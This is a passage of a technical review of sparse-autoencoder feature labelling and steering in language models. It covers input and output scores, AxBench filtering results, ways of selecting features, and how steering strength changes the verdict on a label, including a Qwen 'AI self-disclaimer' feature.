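*SAEs Are Good for Steering* measures features' input and output roles separately, without using written labels. Unlike output features, input features mainly track patterns in the text being read. Both scores start from the projection of a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens with the highest scores in this projection.

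For the input score, the researchers take up to 100 passages from Neuronpedia in which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in the projection:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. Steering adds 10 times the activity of the most active feature on that prompt. In each run, they find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, written $\ell^*$, and compute

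$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

The factor containing the rank hardly affects the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of at least 1% can't rank below 100th, so its factor is at least 0.9996. Most projected tokens are also very unlikely to follow "In my experience," without steering. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely token on the list. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, and its main use is choosing which features to steer with.

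### "Hair" and "primary"

The paper illustrates the two roles with a feature for "hair" and one for "primary". The projection of feature 8827 in layer 22 begins with five forms of the word "hair". Its output score is 0.81, so amplifying the feature makes the model assign a probability of about 81% to a form of "hair" as the next token. At a suitable strength, the model continues "She saw a" by describing a girl with messy hair in a crowd. The feature's input score is 0, meaning it was never most active on a word in its projection. It presumably responds to words that often come before "hair".

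Feature 9508 in layer 8 shows the opposite pattern, with a high input score and a low output score. Its projection begins with five forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.82, which would be consistent with 37 matches in 45 passages, and its output score is 0.000005. With moderate steering, the model continues "She saw a" by describing a teacher responsible for teaching her son, which the paper classes as no effect. With strong steering, the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

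The "primary" feature arguably meets Paulo and colleagues' definition of an output feature, because anyone can understand the effect "makes the model write about school". Its output score is close to zero because steering did not promote the words in the projection. The later layers appear to turn "primary" into "school", and the projection leaves those layers out. An intervention score would probably pick up the effect, because it uses text the whole model has written.

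The input score of 0 for "hair" is also hard to interpret. The list contains the words that this feature promotes, so the input score only measures whether the feature activates on those same words. If the feature were active on every description of a hairstyle, "descriptions of hairstyles" would be a very good activation-based label, but the input score would still be 0 unless the activating words were on the list. A low input score can therefore mean that the inputs are hard to describe, or just that they differ from the words on the list.

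### Features that score high on both

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* samples 100 features from each layer, or 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Only a few have high scores for both roles, and the rest have a high score for one or neither.

The way the scores are defined makes it likely that few features will score high on both. Both scores use the same list, so a feature will usually score high on both only if it promotes the words that activate it. A model would rarely need such a feature, because text seldom repeats a word immediately. The result shows that features seldom promote the words that activate them, but features with describable inputs may still have describable outputs.

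The paper calls the exceptions hybrid features, and most of its examples respond to one word and promote another that often follows it. A feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Its projection is almost entirely forms of "contact" in various languages, but "lenses" ranks 18th, and the steered model writes "lenses" repeatedly. Other hybrid features promote "been" after "have", "term" after "long" and "statement" after "mission".

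These features seem to work like the "primary" feature, except that the associated word is in the top 20 tokens. If the researchers had listed only 15, the "contact" feature would probably have counted as a pure input feature.

They checked the association with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

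Here $a$ is a word that the steered model wrote and $b$ is the top token in the projection. A value of zero means the words occur together as often as chance predicts. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher values than the others, whatever their output score. Features with only a high output score had negative values on average, probably because the steered model often wrote the top token itself, and words rarely follow themselves. The comparison covers only the 100 to 200 word pairs per model with an available value. Still, it suggests that many input features consistently promote the words that usually follow the ones they respond to.

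A feature like this could easily mislead someone who chooses features by label. Its activating text and its vocabulary projection would both suggest the label "contact", but the steered model would write about lenses. So an activation-based label and a projection label may agree and still both fail to name the effect of steering. The 41% of features for which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar labels could include features like this, because the label "contact" would probably pass their choice test on text about contact lenses.

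### How the scores change with depth

In the first half of both Gemma models, the median input score is high and the median output score is close to zero. In the last third the pattern is reversed, and in between both medians are low. Some features differ greatly from the others in their layer, so a feature still needs to be tested even when its layer is known. In the 26-layer model, for example, one feature for "exposure" in layer 16 has an input score of 0.8 and an output score of 0, and the "mission" hybrid is in layer 20.

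The other studies measured different things, and they agree better about outputs than about inputs.

| Study | Basis of the scores | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEs Are Good for Steering* | Projected tokens, for SAE features in Gemma 2 | High in the first half, near zero in the last third | Near zero in the first half, high in the last third |
| Paulo and colleagues | Written labels, for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B | Lower in the first few layers, then level | Rises with depth |
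| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Projection labels, for features in several models | Not compared here | Rises with depth |
| Puri and colleagues | Activation-based labels, for neurons in Gemma 2 2B | Lowest at layer 12 of the four layers tested | Highest at layer 25, but tiny throughout |

Paulo and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on the output side because their intervention score does not use the projection. If only the projection-based measures rose with depth, they could be rising because the projection becomes more accurate when it skips fewer layers.

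Puri and colleagues provide little evidence on this point. Their faithfulness scores were 0.009 at layer 3, 0.016 at layer 12, 0.011 at layer 20 and 0.025 at layer 25. Taking the best of several steering strengths could produce differences of that size by chance. They also tuned their method on layer 20, and they tested only features whose labels did reasonably well on inputs.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from activating text do about as well in late layers as in middle ones, but the input score in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* falls almost to zero there. These findings can both be true if late features activate on one set of words and promote another. A written label can name the activating words, but the input score counts them only if they are also in the projection. This suggests that the reputation feature is not typical of late layers, where an explainer can describe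 most features' inputs about as well as those of earlier features.

The earliest layers show the reverse, with high input scores but relatively poor written labels. One feature in layer 0 is active on the letters "in" in "elastin", "fibrillin" and a mathematical command. Its projection contains similar fragments, which gives it an input score of 0.89. An explainer that looks for a shared meaning might miss a pattern that is only about spelling.

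Puri and colleagues found that layer 12 was the hardest to label from activating text. Its average clarity was 0.44, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 in the other three layers. When they inspected 50 of its neurons by hand, they found that many responded to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues' SAE features show no such dip. SAEs are meant to separate unrelated concepts that share a neuron, which may explain the difference.

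### Why Gemma's early layers look so clear

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. In layer 0, a feature that detects a word probably writes in a direction close to that word's vector. Projecting this direction onto the vocabulary then returns the same word, whether or not the feature makes the model more likely to output it. This may explain many of the high input scores in early layers.

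Liu and Deng compare Gemma 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices for input and output. They measure the share of features that have a coherent projection, in which the top tokens have similar spellings and vectors and a few tokens clearly stand out. In Gemma 2, this share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the final layer.

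Llama's early features do respond to particular words, but seeing this requires a different projection. When Liu and Deng multiply the encoder direction by the input matrix, the share of coherent features is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The input score uses the decoder direction and the output matrix, so it would probably be low throughout Llama's early layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* tests only Gemma 2 and names this as a limitation. The rise towards the end of the model appears in both families, so it doesn't depend on a shared matrix.

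This may also explain why, in the pilot experiment of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels produced from the encoder direction and the embedding matrix did poorly even on an input-side test. The pilot used 64 features from Llama's 32 layers, presumably one for each layer and type of SAE. If so, about two thirds of them came from layers where this projection rarely contains a coherent group of words.

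Liu and Deng also checked whether coherent projections are related to the model's behaviour. They took 100 features per layer with coherent projections in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, removed each one on the prompt that activated it most, and measured how much the logit of its top projected token changed. They compared this with the change from removing another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of matching length. Removing the original feature changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. They ignored the direction of the change, so the test shows that the feature affects its top projected token but not that it promotes it.

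### Features in the middle layers

Features with low scores for both roles could have effects that no list of words describes. Liu and Deng looked at attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feature can change which earlier positions the current one attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. In the Gemma models, scores for how well features match each other in the next attention layer are highest in the middle of the model, where the fewest features have coherent projections.

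To test this role, they removed features that their analysis had identified as specialised for attention. This changed the relevant attention pattern far more than removing comparison features did, with median ratios of at least 43 for features that direct a position's search and at least 9 for features that attract attention. The effect of such a feature on the output depends on what the other positions contain. Amplifying it might therefore produce text about different subjects after different prompts, in which case a short output-centric label would do badly on any of the tests described so far.

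Some features score low only because the projection misses their effects, even though those effects have a simple description. Liu and colleagues avoid the projection by having an AI agent write separate labels for a feature's inputs and outputs. They used 250 features, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B. A label passes the input test if at least 80% of the prompts that fit it activate the feature and at least 80% of closely related prompts that don't fit it leave the feature inactive. The output test compares the label with the tokens whose logits change under steering.

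Both labels passed for 215 of the 250 features, or 86%. Of these 215, only 29.3% had two labels with essentially the same meaning. Another 63.7% had labels with different but related meanings. One feature in layer 12 is active on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and one in layer 6 is active on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". The remaining 7.0% had labels with no evident connection. For example, a feature in layer 0 is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

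The 86% pass rate is probably inflated. The agent has up to 10 rounds to revise its labels and can change the steering prompts when the output label fails, so some labels may pass only with prompts chosen to suit them. Because the test uses logits, it can also count effects too faint to appear in a short sample of text. Such faint effects may be why Paulo and colleagues found low intervention scores in early layers.

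Even so, the result does not fit easily with a simple division into input features and output features. Most of the features had a usable description of their inputs and another of their outputs, and the two descriptions matched more closely for some features than for others. Features like the reputation feature, which have a clear effect but no good input label, would be among the 35 that failed at least one test. Liu and colleagues leave those 35 out of their comparison of meanings, so it gives no estimate of how common such features are.

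## Whether output-side scores find features that steer well

A benchmark that steers with features chosen by their labels is partly a test of the labels. SAE features did badly on *AxBench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Several later papers argue that SAEs can steer well and that the benchmark used the wrong features or poor labels.

### How AxBench scores a feature

AxBench uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept is the Neuronpedia label of an SAE feature, and the experimenters steer with that feature while the model answers 10 ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

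$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent answer about the right concept scores zero if it ignores the instruction. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for each concept, and the other five determine the score.

In Gemma 2 9B, steering with SAE features scored an average of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so at most 19% of the answers at layer 20 and 14% at layer 31 had no zero rating. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 1.075 and 1.072. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights for each concept, scored 0.602 and 0.580.

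The harmonic mean penalises steering that produces the concept but ruins the answer. *AxBench* cites several earlier studies, including Bhalla and colleagues (2024), that found this trade-off in SAEs and other steering methods. In the benchmark's own runs, stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instructions.

This makes the overall score a poor measure of a label, because only the concept rating depends on the label. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model discuss baseball whatever the user asks, the label is accurate but the feature scores close to zero. Flaws in the labels may still explain part of the poor result. The benchmark's creators say that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

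### Filtering by output score

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reran the benchmark on the two Gemma 2 9B layers after removing features with low output scores. The output score is roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely token in the feature's vocabulary projection. The average steering scores were as follows.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
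| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with an unfiltered rerun of the benchmark. The paper describes the improvement as nearly threefold, and the filtered scores are 2.9 and 3.4 times as high as the published ones. But the rerun beat the published scores even without a filter, which accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gain at layer 31.

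The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher scores. Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers, whereas the rerun averages each rating over five answers and then takes the harmonic mean. Suppose two answers discuss the concept and ignore the instruction, the other three do the opposite, and all five are perfectly fluent. Every answer scores zero under AxBench's method. The rerun would average the ratings to 0.8, 1.2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.16. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises it most when a feature produces the concept only at the expense of the instruction.

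The rerun also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different rule for choosing the steering strength. Two later studies that kept AxBench's order of averaging got unfiltered scores close to the published ones, which supports the averaging explanation.

Comparisons with the published scores of other methods are therefore unreliable. According to the paper, filtered SAE features beat every other method that edits the model's internal vectors at layer 31. The best of those other methods, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, had a published score of 0.401. But the unfiltered features had already scored 0.387 in the rerun, so the filter did little to close the gap with that method.

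### Better features or easier concepts

Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, and the filter removes both together. The paper describes no search for a replacement, so someone interested in a removed concept would be left without a feature. The higher scores are therefore evidence that some existing pairs steer better than others, but not that the filter found a better feature for any concept.

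The paper doesn't report how many pairs passed the strictest filter, but the averages set an upper limit. Since the removed features can't average less than zero, at most 54% of the pairs at layer 20 and 82% at layer 31 passed. The true shares are probably much lower, because in a separate sample from all layers even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. If a fifth of the pairs passed, the removed features averaged 0.23 at layer 20 and 0.37 at layer 31. In that case, the filter discarded many features at layer 31 that steered almost as well as the ones it kept.

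The surviving concepts may also be easier. A high output score requires one token to become very likely, which favours features about particular words. A judge can easily spot such a word, and a model can fit it into an answer to almost any instruction. Scoring the prompting method on the surviving concepts alone would show how much this matters. If prompting also did better on them, the filter would have selected easier concepts as well as better features.

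In another experiment, the researchers did test whether removing features at random helps. They steered features on 50 short openings and counted how many tokens from each feature's projection appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, about 0.8 for those in later layers, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement, which rules out chance. But some agreement between the output score and the count is inevitable because both use the same list of tokens. The AxBench result is better evidence about labels, because the judge looks for the concept in the label and the output score doesn't use the label.

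### Different features for the same concept

Testing whether a selection method finds better features requires keeping the concept the same and changing the feature. *AxBench* includes such a comparison for an input-side method. For each concept, the experimenters chose the SAE feature whose activity best separated example texts with the concept from texts without it. This made the features much better at detecting the concepts. The probability that a text with the concept activated the feature more than a text without it rose from 0.695 to 0.917, averaged over the four layers. But it did not improve steering, and the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

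Better features exist for some concepts. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese or weather forecasts. The agents write test passages and see which features the passages activate, but they can't steer during the search. The evaluators then steer with the chosen feature, and a judge rates how strongly the resulting text expresses the concept. The score is the improvement over unsteered text or text steered in a random direction, whichever the judge rates higher.

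On a set of 20 tasks, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts with the concept from other texts (the input side), close to the 98.9 scored by a set of reference features. For steering (the output side), the best agent scored 31.5 on the same tasks, far below the reference features' 57.8.

Part of the gap could come from steering strength, which the evaluators calibrated for the agents' features to limit degenerate text but left at a preset value for the reference features. The gap also isn't evidence for choosing features by their outputs, because the benchmark's creators picked most of the reference features by how they activated on test texts. Those texts included the ones later used for scoring, which gave the reference features an advantage on the input side.

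In individual tasks, the text a feature was active on was only loosely related to how well it steered. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature that was only weakly active on Portuguese text but steered slightly better than the reference feature (88.8 compared with 85.0). For real estate listings, Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature because it was also active on some non-housing advertisements. Kimi K3 accepted it and got stronger steering, but 52.5% of the steered texts were degenerate, compared with 32.5%.

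### Labels from tagged posts

A different approach is to improve the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take labels from the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measure the share of tokens in a post on which it is active, and predict that the post has a certain tag if the share exceeds a threshold. They score each pairing of a feature and a tag with

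$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$ counts correct predictions of the tag, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. The weight $w$ depends on the tag's frequency $\pi$ and a constant $\pi_0$, which they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about 10 times as much as a miss. This favours high thresholds, which mainly pick out posts that deal with the subject at length.

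They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these features, the AxBench score for several forums was about equal to LoRA's published score but below prompting's.

The tags seem to be easier concepts than Neuronpedia's labels, because prompting also scored higher with them. But this doesn't fully explain steering's higher scores. Steering had much lower concept ratings than prompting with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels, and most of this gap disappeared with the tags. Prompting's ratings reflect how well the model can express a concept when asked and how easily the judge recognises it, so if steering with a feature scores nearly as high, the feature's label describes its effect well.

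Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the success came from labels based on activity alone. Those labels predicted steering effects that weren't used to choose them. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method found better features as well as better labels.

This seems to conflict with AxBench's finding that better detection did not improve steering. The results may differ because AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches among all combinations of features and tags. Concepts without a good feature therefore counted in AxBench's average but not in theirs. Their results show that labels based on activity can predict steering very well for the clearest matches, but provide little evidence about a typical feature in a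 dictionary of 131,000.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated the average input-side score and the average AxBench steering score over 100 features. The input-side score is the judge's accuracy in a detection test with 14 passages.

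They measured the relationship with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of all pairs of SAEs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better input-side score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity may account for part of this. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, $\tau$ was 0.54, but it was slightly negative among those with 520 or 820. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The input-side score is also hard to compare across levels. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so with a very sparse SAE a judge that always answers "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. In a dense SAE, many of the random passages would activate the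 feature, and the same judge would do much worse.

A correlation across SAEs also doesn't show whether, within one SAE, the features with better input-side scores steer better, which is what someone choosing a feature needs to know. The small correlations that Jedryszek and Crook found across individual features are more relevant to that choice, although they come from a much smaller model.

### Selecting by change in confidence

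Wang, Hu and colleagues also propose a new way of selecting features, based on how much steering changes the model's confidence in its next token. Their general measure averages over the $k$ most likely tokens, but they set $k = 1$, which reduces it to

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\max} - \log p'_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ and $p'_{\max}$ are the probabilities of the most likely token without and with steering. If steering raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −1.39, and if steering lowers it to 0.05, the change is +1.39. The method looks for large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, it ignores which tokens become more likely, so it can detect an effect that the vocabulary projection misses. But it can't tell whether the effect has anything to do with the label.

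| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score raised steering scores by 71% to 80%, which confirms the earlier result on new SAEs and another family of models. The new method beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, or 30% on average. But the paper reports an average improvement of 52.5%, perhaps because it averages percentages over individual SAEs, where a low starting score can produce a very large percentage.

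The comparison is probably biased towards the new method. For each SAE, the researchers formed several groups of features with large changes in confidence, tested how well each group steered, and kept the best group. Some groups had five features or fewer, so their averages were noisy. Suppose the scores of individual features had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The best of 10 independent groups of five would beat the true average by about 0.2 even if the selection method were useless. The actual groups overlapped, which would reduce this effect, but the whole gain for Gemma 2 2B was 0.195.

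According to the paper's abstract, the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection. However, the researchers correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, which gave a $\tau$ of −0.07. Suppose that selection doubled every SAE's steering score, from 0.1 to 0.2 for one and from 0.2 to 0.4 for another. Interpretability would be unrelated to the percentage gain, but the SAEs would rank the same as before. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but interpretability could still be related to steering among the selected features.

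### When several features share a concept

A feature may also steer weakly because the SAE has divided its concept among several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once, for example to make text less toxic. These methods usually rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs. Adding more top-ranked features stopped helping after a point and sometimes made results worse. The researchers also tried keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random versions beat the original top 100, although a few might do so by chance even if the ranking were sound.

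Their own method replaces some of the top-ranked features with others whose decoder directions are similar to those of the highest-ranked ones. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Many of the gains are too small to matter, but similarity seems to help. In a toxicity test, using random features instead of similar ones lowered the success rate by two to six points.

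Someone searching by label would not have found many of these features. The top-ranked feature for reducing toxicity was labelled as references to creativity and personal expression in arts and design. Another was labelled as differing perspectives in relationships, and one of its neighbours as technical errors in programming. Because so many features were steered together, it is impossible to tell which of these labels are wrong. Some of the features may contribute nothing, and others may have effects that their labels leave out.

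### What steering success says about a label

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm a label as the "ground truth", because a label derived from one dataset might reflect only that dataset's quirks. Their own experiment is a good example. The labels came from forum posts, and the steered model brought up the same subjects when answering unrelated instructions, which a quirk of the forum data would be unlikely to cause.

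However, this confirms only what the label implies about the feature's effect, not about the text that activates the feature. Like the choice test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, AxBench can't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a low overall score may mean only that the steered answers ignored the instructions. Even a concept rating of zero can be misleading. Jørgensen and Hansen found that some texts received zeros although their subject was close to the label or matched it fully. A fairer test of a label would use only the concept rating and compare it with the ratings, for the same label, of text from a prompted model and text steered in a random direction. If the judge doesn't find the concept even in the prompted text, a low rating for the steered text is not evidence against the label.

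## How steering strength changes the verdict on a label

AxBench steers each feature at 14 strengths but reports the result at only one, and most tests of labels also give a single score per feature. The model's text can change several times over that range. A label may fit the text at one strength but not at another, so the verdict depends partly on which strength the experimenter examines.

### From no effect to repetition

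Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which each unit of strength adds a fixed amount $m_t$ to the logit of token $t$. At strength $\alpha$, the token's probability is

$$p_\alpha(t) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{\alpha m_t}}{\sum_s p(s)\,e^{\alpha m_s}}$$

A token gains probability only while its $m_t$ is above the average across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average, so most promoted tokens become more likely at first and then less likely. Only the token with the largest $m_t$ keeps gaining probability.

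Suppose that the trade-war feature has $m = 0$ for "market", 1 for "conflict" and 2 for "war", and that these are the only possible next tokens.

| Strength | "market" | "conflict" | "war" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.13 |

At the divergences that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, 0.25 and 0.5, "conflict" is still more likely than "war", and a judge would see a theme, whereas at strength 4 the judge would mostly see one word. The label "conflict" would do best in the middle of the sweep and "war" at the end, although the feature is the same.

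The researchers checked their predictions on eleven real models with twelve concepts, such as joy and evil. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it, rather than an SAE feature. As steering strength increased, the share of steered texts in which a judge found the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases the share dipped because a punctuation mark became the most likely token. Steering in either direction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. This damage grew with the square of the strength at first and levelled off at very large strengths.

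The effect of steering levels off as strength increases because the model normalises its residual stream vector before computing the logits. Once the added vector is much larger than everything else, the logits approach that vector's vocabulary projection, whatever the prompt. Text from extreme steering will therefore agree with a label based on this projection almost by construction, and gives little evidence of how the later layers normally use the feature.

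SAE-based steering shows a similar trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven types of question. As the steering coefficient increased, the output matched the target type better, but fluency fell at large values. At small coefficients, a judge would reject a good label because the output has not changed yet. At large coefficients, the verdict depends on whether the scoring rule penalises repetitive text, which AxBench's does and FADE's does not.

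### A disclaimer feature that stops producing disclaimers

This simple picture assumes that the experimenter knows what the vector promotes, but an SAE feature's label is only a guess. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, tests whether the labels of individual features hold across a range of coefficients. The grid combines each coefficient with steering by one feature, several features together, or a random direction. The models are instruction-following versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked features that were especially active when a model answered introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?", and labelled them from the answers that activated them most.

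One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top answers typically began by denying personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered this feature while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?", collecting 96 answers per coefficient. In the table, vocabulary is the variety of words relative to unsteered answers. An answer is intact if it repeats no five-word phrase and its vocabulary is varied enough.

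| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Vocabulary | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

A judge who saw only the answers at −1000 would think the label was excellent, since suppressing the feature removed nearly all disclaimers. At −500, the evidence would weakly support the label. At +500, the judge would reject it, because amplifying a disclaimer feature made disclaimers much rarer. The model instead wrote that it was deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought. At +1000, the contemplative phrases repeated in loops.

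Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature's normal operating range, not what its direction does in general. The Qwen evidence is weaker than it first looks, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact and most of the contemplative text was already breaking down.

Their clean case is a Gemma feature with a similar label. Suppressing it with a coefficient of −200 made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6% without steering. Vocabulary variety stayed at 0.98 of its normal level, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Disclaimers became less common, as the label predicts, but 61.1% of the answers still contained one, down from 97.2%, so most answers had both the new voice and a disclaimer. The label's fault is that it leaves out the change of voice, which a test that only counted disclaimers would miss.

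A relabelling experiment suggests that part of the Qwen problem was a poor label. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that activated the Qwen feature most, without saying where they came from. In two runs, Claude described introspective reflection and never mentioned disclaimers. That label would have predicted the contemplative voice fairly well. When given steered text instead, Claude described contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". Only the steered sample included recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, so this extra detail may come from the choice of prompts as much as from the steering.

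### How far a few features generalise

The researchers don't estimate how common such features are. They looked closely at three Qwen features besides the top-ranked one. A feature for humans creating art behaved as a simple account would predict. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in 0% of answers at a steering strength of −1000, 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500. A feature for metaphysical questions seemed to reverse at +1000, but 88.9% of those outputs were word loops or nonsense.

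They also screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 texts and a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged a feature if, at some coefficient, its usual vocabulary disappeared while the text stayed coherent. It flagged one feature, whose text turned out to be a comma-separated string of words. It missed the disclaimer feature because that feature's usual vocabulary became more common at +500.

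In a second screen, the researchers looked for any large shift in vocabulary. Models reviewed the ten most shifted cases that had passed a coherence check and rejected all ten as degenerate text. The disclaimer feature at +500 ranked second on this measure, so it was probably one of the ten. These results don't show that changes of voice are rare, because Qwen's text deteriorates at the strengths where its style changes, leaving little coherent text in which to find one. The researchers did not run the screen on Llama or Gemma, although Llama kept its normal variety of words while one amplified feature brought talk of AI capabilities into 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres.

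A common check for broken text looks for very short outputs, one word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character. It flagged none of the Qwen answers at +500. Another check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. It was misleading here because recycled phrases are easy to predict, while a real change of voice is surprising. The disclaimer feature's text at +500 was 6.8 times as surprising as normal text, and the comma-separated junk only 1.3 to 1.5 times. A test that relies on either check may count repetition as successful steering.

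### Steering several features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered the Qwen disclaimer feature together with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. The three features' decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so adding all three at a coefficient of 500 moves the model's vector by about 955 instead of 500. Amplifying all three put philosophical words into 88.9% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres. Amplifying the philosophy feature alone did so in none of the answers at +500 but in 55.6% at +1000, where the push is about as large as that of all three together. More than half of the apparent advantage of combining the features therefore came from the larger push.

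Suppressing the three features together sometimes left the outline of a recipe with invented codes where the ingredients should be. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the vector by a similar amount. Five sets of three unrelated features never produced this result in 360 texts, although some damaged the text more in other ways. The researchers infer that the three features can substitute for one another and that the model needs at least one of them to fill in content. If so, suppressing one feature at a time could make an accurate label look wrong, because the other two would compensate.

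The comparison with a single feature is less secure. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone by a similar amount produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, and the confidence intervals overlap. In Llama, suppressing a single feature as strongly as a set of three reduced the variety of words just as much.

### The same coefficient tests features unequally

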